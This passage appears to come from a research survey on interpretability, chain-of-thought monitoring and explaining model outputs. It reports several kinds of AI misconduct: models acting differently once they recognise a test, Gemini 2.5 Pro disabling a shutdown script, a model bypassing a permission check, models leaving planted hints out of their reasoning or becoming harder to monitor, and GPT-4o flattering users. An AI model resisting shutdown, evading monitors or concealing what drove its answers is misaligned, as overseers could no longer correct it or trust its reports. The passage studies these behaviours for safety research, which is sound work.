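The lens sometimes showed the words "fake" or "fictional" during safety tests, and removing the corresponding representations could bring out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. This is evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, and it is more direct than the written reasoning that OpenAI's researchers searched.

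The lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The study describes it as an approximate and incomplete picture of the workspace. The comparison with the brain is also partial, because a language model lacks the feedback loops that the theory describes. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. For explaining outputs, the main limitation is that most of the model's processing happens outside the workspace, so a list of reportable words doesn't explain it.

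### The argument that neurons were readable all along

Sparse autoencoders became popular because neurons seemed too tangled to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped establish that view, argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mistaken. The essay begins with the old evidence from InceptionV1. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, he now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have.

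The first published example of superposition was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to be spread over several dog neurons. In the example with cats, cars and boats, superposition was useful only because a later layer could separate the concepts again. Cammarata reports that no later part of InceptionV1 recovers the car feature from the dog neurons, and says he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

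He also retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the retrained one. He then varied the network's size by a factor of 300. Neurons in small networks covered broad categories, such as all cars, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. Under superposition, a small network should instead combine unrelated things in one neuron.

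A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or *poles*, separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job (often with small related offshoots), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

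Much of this difference depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one job that grew, but someone who saw only the final neuron might count two. The result also depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes, and Cammarata says the number is only a rough guide. The evidence from image classifiers is stronger because the mixing of jobs disappeared when he changed the design, but it doesn't show that language models work the same way.

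Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea more formally on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few selected groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those experts, the loss rose by 2.9%. This rise is modest but not negligible, since a 2.9% rise from Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 would be about as large as the predicted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher.

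Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Another model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy because a vague description such as "American places" might be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one.

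A harder test was to predict a neuron's activation at each token. The researchers switched the neuron off, then substituted the predicted values where it would have been strongly active. This repaired 73% of the damage they estimated was repairable. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Other researchers were less impressed by the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Potts called it little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture. Nanda's team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards methods that help with specific safety problems, a shift that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained in December 2025. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand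 less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### From one neuron to a whole answer

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right, because naming what a neuron responds to is a small part of explaining an answer. To explain the answer "Austin", the researchers at Anthropic had to find out what activated the Texas features, what those features did next, and whether replacing them changed the answer, none of which is in the label "responds to Texas".

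A neuron's effect can be clearer than its trigger. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that becomes active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and a book of the Bible. The neuron makes the word "John" more likely, which connects the program, John the Ripper, to the book, the Gospel of John. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

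They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron explains the answer. Encouragingly, most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained tools. Steering only requires a change to have the desired effect, so it can work without a full explanation of the answer.

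The main obstacle to explaining an output by a model's neurons is the number involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's test on 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. At that rate, a 100-token reply from the largest model depends on more than 28 million neuron activations, even without the weak ones.

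The test also suggests that Goodfire's figure makes its result look somewhat better than it is. Goodfire did not switch off any neurons in the model's *shared expert*, a group that processes every token. When that group is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough. Neither result contradicts the claim that single neurons are readable, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested. But the results show that larger models leave more neurons to connect for every word, and even the much smaller Dallas diagram took hours of human work.

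## Whether knowledge of a model's internals helps to predict it

An explanation of a model's internals can be wrong even if it is detailed and readable. The explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" was convincing mainly because it implied what would happen when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones. Many internal explanations are never tested this way, and the methods that produce them can give convincing results even when there is nothing to find.

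### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The scanner measures thousands of spots, so some will match any pattern by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

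Méloux and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and *probes* can all give plausible results for networks with random weights. A probe is a simple classifier used to read a fact from a model's activations, such as whether a film review is positive. An accurate probe does not by itself show that the model has worked out that fact.

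Researchers trained probes to classify film reviews from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and from those of 100 copies with random weights. In every layer, the probes on the real BERT did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than the probes on the random copies. Random layers still pass on much of the information about which words a review contains, and a probe can use that information without relying on anything the model has learned.

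The same comparison can also support a claim that a model has learned something. In another small model, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They did fairly well even on the model's initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them. Passing these representations through random layers made the estimates worse. The trained model's final layers gave clearly better estimates than random layers did, so the model had learned to process this information.

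This check needs only 20 random networks for a test at the usual 5% level. If none of them matches the real one, the p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. But a significant result only shows that training made a difference, and the explanation could still be wrong.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a *circuit*, a small part of the network that can produce the behaviour on its own. To check a circuit, they switch off everything else and see whether the output stays the same. Several different circuits for the same behaviour can pass this check.

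Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The output is still always right if we switch off either neuron, so this test doesn't show whether A, B or both together explain the behaviour. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues point out that a different experiment can distinguish between the explanations. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but anyone who thought that only B mattered would have predicted 0. Knowing which experiment to run is much harder in a large model, because a backup route may only operate in certain contexts.

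Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits in it that did this perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 536 interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. For example, one series might check that at least one input is 1 and then that they are not both 1, while another might check whether only the first input is 1 and then whether only the second is.

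The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. These are toy networks, and the researchers accept that large language models might behave differently. But they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

Explanations that fit the same past behaviour can disagree about new inputs, as the example with A and B shows for interventions, so it can matter which one we choose. We therefore need to test an explanation on cases it was not built to fit.

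### Testing explanations with prompt edits

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, introduced a way to run such tests on thousands of naturally occurring behaviours. Their system, CHIVE, was developed in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and works as follows:

1. Run a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations in WildChat.
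2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the replies and look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour.
3. Have an agent guess at causes, edit the prompt to test each guess, and run the model 30 times on every edited version. Another model answers the same yes-or-no question for each reply, which shows how much the edit changed the rate of the behaviour.
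4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and discard the weak cases.

In one case, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B had to explain code that picks a random number using two inputs, called "max" and "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the code returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30, so the misleading names were the cause. In another case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "love" in place of "hooked on", the story stayed a comedy.

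Because the agent's explanations may be partly wrong, Karvonen and colleagues instead used the measured effects of the edits to test whether tools that read activations help to predict behaviour. A predictor saw the conversation and a proposed edit, and gave the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Edits with little effect were still plausible, because the agent had selected them for testing.

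The baseline was a predictor that only read the conversation. Other predictors could also use one of three tools up to five times. Two of these were sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, and the third was an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The predictors could not change the prompt or the activations, since that would have amounted to running the experiment. These are the AUROC scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

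| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help with predicting a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Allowing more queries made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool.

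### Why the tools did not help

The predictors used the tools in at least some cases. In one, Gemma recommended the model MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The natural language autoencoder showed no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor lowered its estimate of the chance that the edit would have an effect from 50% to 25%. The edit had no effect, so the lower estimate was more accurate.

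In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of Gemma's activations referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had slightly favoured the right answer.

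The descriptions usually mentioned the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but both were already in the conversation given to the predictor. The researchers found a description stating the causal connection between the two for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Vaguer clues were common, but adding them to the baseline forecast raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

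The natural language autoencoder also made Claude Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Claude's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

One possible defence of such tools is that they suggest explanations, which researchers can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined this defence using four published cases in which researchers had used a natural language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour, including the Claude model that answered English prompts in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In every case, both models named the right cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. But the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes,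 which may have made guessing easier.

The result is limited because most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and anyone who can run the model can find the effect of an edit directly. Karvonen and colleagues note in their summary for Anthropic that the tools may work better on sophisticated behaviour such as cheating on a test, where the model may more clearly represent what it is doing. They also say that failure on simple, checkable cases is not encouraging for cases that nobody can check.

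### Training models on the results

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, on roughly 40,000 claims each, to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both models improved substantially on new cases, including conversations from a different source. Their AUROC came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's, which had no such training and only read the conversation.

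The training also improved predictions on a test of flattery. A user describes a personal conflict, asks who was in the wrong and adds an opinion, and the model has to predict whether its answer would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted a change, so it was right half the time. After training, its accuracy was about 87%, compared with about 78% for Claude Opus 4.8. The larger Qwen model still almost always predicted no change, and identified only 11% of the cases in which the opinion had affected its answer.

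This improvement probably didn't come from introspection. Llama 3.1 8B, when trained on the data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and the same was true in reverse. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. On new cases, the explanations helped weak models to predict the effects of edits, but misled strong ones with confidently worded details that were often wrong.

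### When the mechanism is already known

Internals have been more useful when researchers already knew which part of the model mattered and could experiment on it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used this knowledge to predict whether a model's answers were correct.

One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to". Earlier research had found that models solve this by working out whether the answer is the first or the second name. To judge an answer to a new prompt, the method:

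1. Records the activations that represent this position.
2. Inserts them into another prompt that the model has already answered correctly, such as one about Carla and David.
3. Checks whether the model now gives the name in the matching position. If its answer to the new prompt was "Ana", it should now say "Carla".
4. Repeats this with several other prompts and uses the share of successes as the score.

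The transplant should work if the model got its answer by the usual route. If the transplant fails, the model probably got its answer another way, and that answer is more likely to be wrong.

There were two main baselines. One was the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own words. The other was a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. These are some of the AUROC scores on prompts that differed from the ones used to develop the methods, taking the best version of each:

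| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Known mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with a name, in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Checking a price range, in another currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recalling facts, with different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, in a longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

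The method based on the known mechanism did best in 8 of 10 such tests. It had little or no overall advantage on familiar prompts, because there a probe can use any pattern that happens to go with correct answers. Many of those patterns disappear when the prompts change, but the mechanism remains if the model is still solving the task the same way.

This is good evidence that causal knowledge can improve forecasts, but it does not conflict with the CHIVE result. Huang and colleagues changed activations, which CHIVE's predictors could not do, and they relied on mechanisms that other researchers had already worked out for narrow tasks. The advantage was smaller on exam questions, where the subjects vary and people know little about the mechanism. The method also requires the model's answer as input, so it predicts whether the answer is correct, not what it will be.

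### Which features change an answer

A forecaster might instead want to know what will happen if someone alters a feature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment from May. When a model answers "What is the color of grass?", at least two features related to green are active. Both respond to similar text and make similar words more likely, but suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other leaves the answer unchanged.

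The researchers could tell the two features apart by looking at the later features that each one influences. The first influences features for naming colours, and the second influences features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. This suggested that the second should matter for a question about the code for green, and suppressing it did change the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

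To test how well this works in general, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ordering would give 0.5 on average. With the usual descriptions, which list the text that activates a feature and the words it promotes, it scored 0.446. Adding the later features to the descriptions improved this to 0.355. In a group of four, that moves the right feature from an average position of about 2.3 to 2.1. The added information helped, but the baseline was barely better than chance, and ten groups is a small sample.

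### Finding a planted goal

In another kind of test, called an *auditing game*, researchers fine-tune a model to have a secret, such as a hidden goal, and others who don't know the secret try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one of these games with teams of researchers in 2025. Later versions have often used AI agents as auditors. Auditors with the tool being tested are compared with auditors without it, and Karvonen and colleagues report that tools like the ones they studied gave clear improvements.

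Some researchers think interpretability tools do better in auditing games than on ordinary behaviour because narrow fine-tuning leaves an obvious trace. In one game, researchers train a model to keep a word secret. An auditor can look at which concepts are active just before the model replies and pick out any that don't appear in the conversation. Ordinary behaviour usually has its cause in the prompt, so there is no such concept to find. Results in these games also vary a lot with how the researchers planted the secret, so success in them may be weak evidence that the tools would detect goals that arise on their own.

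Knowledge of a model's internals has helped in at least one case where researchers had not planted the problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The ordinary tests, which were the baseline, had missed the problem completely. The rate in real use may differ from 8%, because changing activations can have side effects.

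### Full understanding or practical results

The DeepMind team uses this case to argue against trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years developing. The researchers also didn't need to understand most of what the model was doing.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mainly trying to make their reconstructions more accurate. It learned little from this work about whether the autoencoders were useful, and more from practical tests. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were useful, however, for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

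The team gives other reasons for its change of direction. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Modern models also write long chains of thought and use tools over many steps, which most existing methods handle poorly. The team now picks a concrete task with a measurable result and tries the simplest methods first.

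In one such project, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down while it was solving mathematics problems. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. Without examining the model's activations, the researchers predicted that clarifying which instruction took priority would stop this behavior. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took precedence, the model always complied.

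Others still want full understanding. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, replies that researchers are finding increasingly simple circuits that rigorously match the model, and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. Complete access to a network makes experiments easier, but it doesn't reduce the number of parts an explanation has to cover.

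*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 essay, makes a more pointed criticism. It warns that if work on internals has to beat methods that ignore them, only the work that wins the comparison will survive, even if it adds nothing to understanding. This is a real risk, since early work on a good theory may do worse than a crude method for years. But the team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows the opposite risk, that researchers can spend a long time improving a measure without knowing whether they understand anything better.

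### Prediction as a test of understanding

Both sides could accept successful predictions as evidence. DeepMind's team counts making a prediction from a hypothesis as a suitable practical task, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, has long argued that someone who can explain every possible outcome equally well knows nothing about which one will happen. On this view, researchers who claim to understand a model should predict what it will do before they see its output.

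testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, applies this demand to Goodfire's claim that neurons are readable. The post proposes asking whether an explanation predicts behaviour in new situations better than simply reading the prompt does. It suggests trying gibberish, attacks and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. CHIVE's baseline is almost exactly this test, although it used mostly ordinary conversations, and the three tools failed it.

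Comparing against a baseline is essential, because Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits fairly well without access to Gemma's activations. Requiring someone to predict a model's exact answer can also be too strict when the model samples its words at random. Even someone who fully understood the model could not predict its next answer, but they should be able to predict how an edit to the prompt would change the probability of each answer.

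Claims about what a model believed are the hardest to test this way. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that bypassed a permission check and was reported to view this as legitimate. The report is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check without that belief, which is a prediction. Testing it would require changing that belief and nothing else, and it is often unclear how to do so. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on tools that read activations as no more than suggestive until those tools do better on cases that people can check.

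## Explaining an output from the model's own account and from records

Most people who want to know why a chatbot gave an answer read the reasoning it wrote beforehand or ask it, rather than examine its activations. When a model misbehaves after release, investigators may have only written records. But a model can write a convincing reason that had no effect on its answer.

### When written reasoning is part of the computation

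A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how long a calculation it can do for a single token. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit. When a model writes "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", then reads both numbers back and adds them to get 408, the chain of thought is part of the computation.

A model can also reach an answer first and then write a rationalisation, which is reasoning that supports the answer but did not produce it.

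To find out which has happened, we can change "68" to "78" and let the model continue. If it answers 418, it used the written step. If it still answers 408, it either noticed the mistake or got the answer another way. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an early study of this kind, in which Lanham and colleagues cut short or paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models, or added mistakes to it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

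Reasoning can pass this test and still leave out something important. A model might add up an applicant's debts correctly and base its refusal on the total, without mentioning that the applicant's postcode led it to look for reasons to refuse.

### The hint experiment

Researchers look for such omissions by planting an influence themselves:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer. For example, the prompt might add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
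3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of these chains of thought acknowledge that the hint influenced the answer.

Suppose a model answers 700 questions correctly without a hint, but switches to a wrong answer on 140 of them when a hint suggests it. If the model acknowledges the hint in 56 of those 140 cases, its acknowledgement rate is 40%. The rate excludes the other 560 questions, so it doesn't measure how often hints change the model's answers.

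Some switches may also be due to chance. If 40 of the 140 would have happened without the hint, the hint caused only 100, and the acknowledgment rate should be 56%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by asking open-ended questions, where a random answer is unlikely to match the hint.

The idea goes back to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that they compared similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature, such as a suggested answer. The feature changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention it, so the written reasoning could not be the only link between the question and the answer.

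In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used six types of hint to test two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness. When reinforcement learning made a model rely more on such hints to get a high reward, the model mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

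Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They depended more on a model's family and training method than on its size. When the hint was someone's opinion, the average rate was 53.9%.

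These rates depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. The newer models seem to do better than those tested in 2025, but comparisons between studies are rough. A separate keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A keyword doesn't prove that the model acknowledged the hint's influence, but people who read only the final answer would miss many of these signs.

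*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model does much of its processing in parallel, and a few sentences can't describe all of it. The paper also warns that developers who optimise for this measure may get models that are better at mentioning hints but not at reporting what determined the answer.

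This is a fair objection to treating the rate as a measure of dishonesty. But an explanation that leaves out the postcode would still mislead an applicant who was refused because of it. Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

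A professor's opinion is simple enough that a model can use it without writing about it. On harder tasks, a model is less able to reason without writing out its steps, according to *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR suggests thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad. If a model needs the scratchpad to complete a task, the important steps should appear there.

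METR gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed to solve in ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a sentence and adding 4,002. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the model could not work out without written reasoning. It found only three runs in which the model may have neither shown its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

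This standard is looser than the one in the hint experiment. In METR's illustration, the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is made up, but a reader can still see where the answer came from. Under a stricter standard, which required the models to acknowledge the clue, they were unreliable even with complex clues.

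METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether there had been one. o3 correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. Even with accuracy this high, it would produce many false alarms if the behaviour were rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, o3 would flag about 99 of them, along with about 376 runs that didn't use one.

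The models often ignored the clues, so METR used a rather unnatural prompt to make them use the clues more. METR acknowledges that this prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often. METR also tried modest amounts of prompting to make the models hide their reasoning, but this did not change the overall result.

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each of 11 models, they chose 60 science questions that the model could usually answer. They measured how often it gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it gave that answer when there was no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. (This is a share of all runs, so we can't compare it directly with an acknowledgement rate.)

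With hints that required a calculation, the largest difference was 5 points. When models used these hints, they wrote out the calculation. However, the experiment can't show whether a model that ignored one of these hints was unable to decode it or could have decoded it but solved the question itself instead.

Dhoot and Hao therefore also tested which hints each model could decode without written reasoning. One hint is the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4, where 0 stands for A, 1 for B and so on. The remainder is 2, so the hint points to C. This is easier than it looks, because only the last two digits of each number affect the remainder. Most models needed written reasoning to decode such hints, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Even when models could have used a hint without written reasoning, they usually mentioned it. For every combination of model and hint type, models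 that followed the hint failed to mention it at most 30% of the time.

This suggests that models often show reasoning they don't need to show. This habit is useful, but Dhoot and Hao warn that it could disappear if developers trained models against monitors. Stronger models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* (September 2026), reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the evidence that such models could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which they were told to evade it.

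### Asking a model about its own activations

Someone who doesn't trust the written reasoning can ask the model directly what is happening inside it. But even a correct reply may come from training data. For example, a chatbot that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model has probably just learned to say so. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) therefore requires that the model's report would have changed if its internal state had been different.

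Lindsey tested this by inserting concepts into the activations of several Claude models:

1. Make a steering vector for a concept, such as bread, by comparing the model's activations when someone asks about that word with its average activations for other words.
2. Tell the model that researchers may insert "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the vector while the model answers. In control trials, add nothing.
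4. Count a success only if the model reports an inserted thought before it names the concept, and names it correctly.

The order matters because a strong vector can make the model output "bread". The model could then infer from that output that something had happened, without any access to its activations.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and insertion strength that gave the best results. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms, as did models without fine-tuning. Lindsey also inserted the concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. This didn't increase the rate of yes answers, so the vectors were not just making the models more likely to answer yes in general.

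Success also depended on how Lindsey asked. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues later confirmed moderate detection rates without false alarms across a range of prompts. They attribute the ability largely to the training that turns a model into an assistant.

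Even a successful report can include invented details. After Lindsey inserted a concept related to text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly connected it with shouting, but also described it as "overly intense", which nobody could check. In another experiment, Lindsey replaced the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it if Lindsey had inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activations.

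This is evidence that models have some access to their internal states, but noticing one strong, artificial concept is much easier than explaining a loan decision. Models also have trouble predicting their own behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar found in their tests. A model's account of itself can suggest a cause, which someone then has to test by other means.

### Why GPT-4o began to flatter its users

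After a release, a developer may have to explain a change in a model's behaviour across millions of conversations, and the cause may not appear in any of them. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and started withdrawing it on Monday.

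OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

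An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward depends on how much weight the users' ratings get:

| Weight of users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.78 |

If one change raises the weight from 20% to 40%, the honest answer stays ahead. If a second change raises it by another 20 points, the flattering answer moves ahead. Someone who tested each change separately would have seen no problem.

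OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. The update generally did well on the other tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, perhaps because it flattered them. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The testers' remarks may seem a clearer warning in hindsight than they were at the time, because the testers were more worried about tone and style and hadn't explicitly identified flattery.

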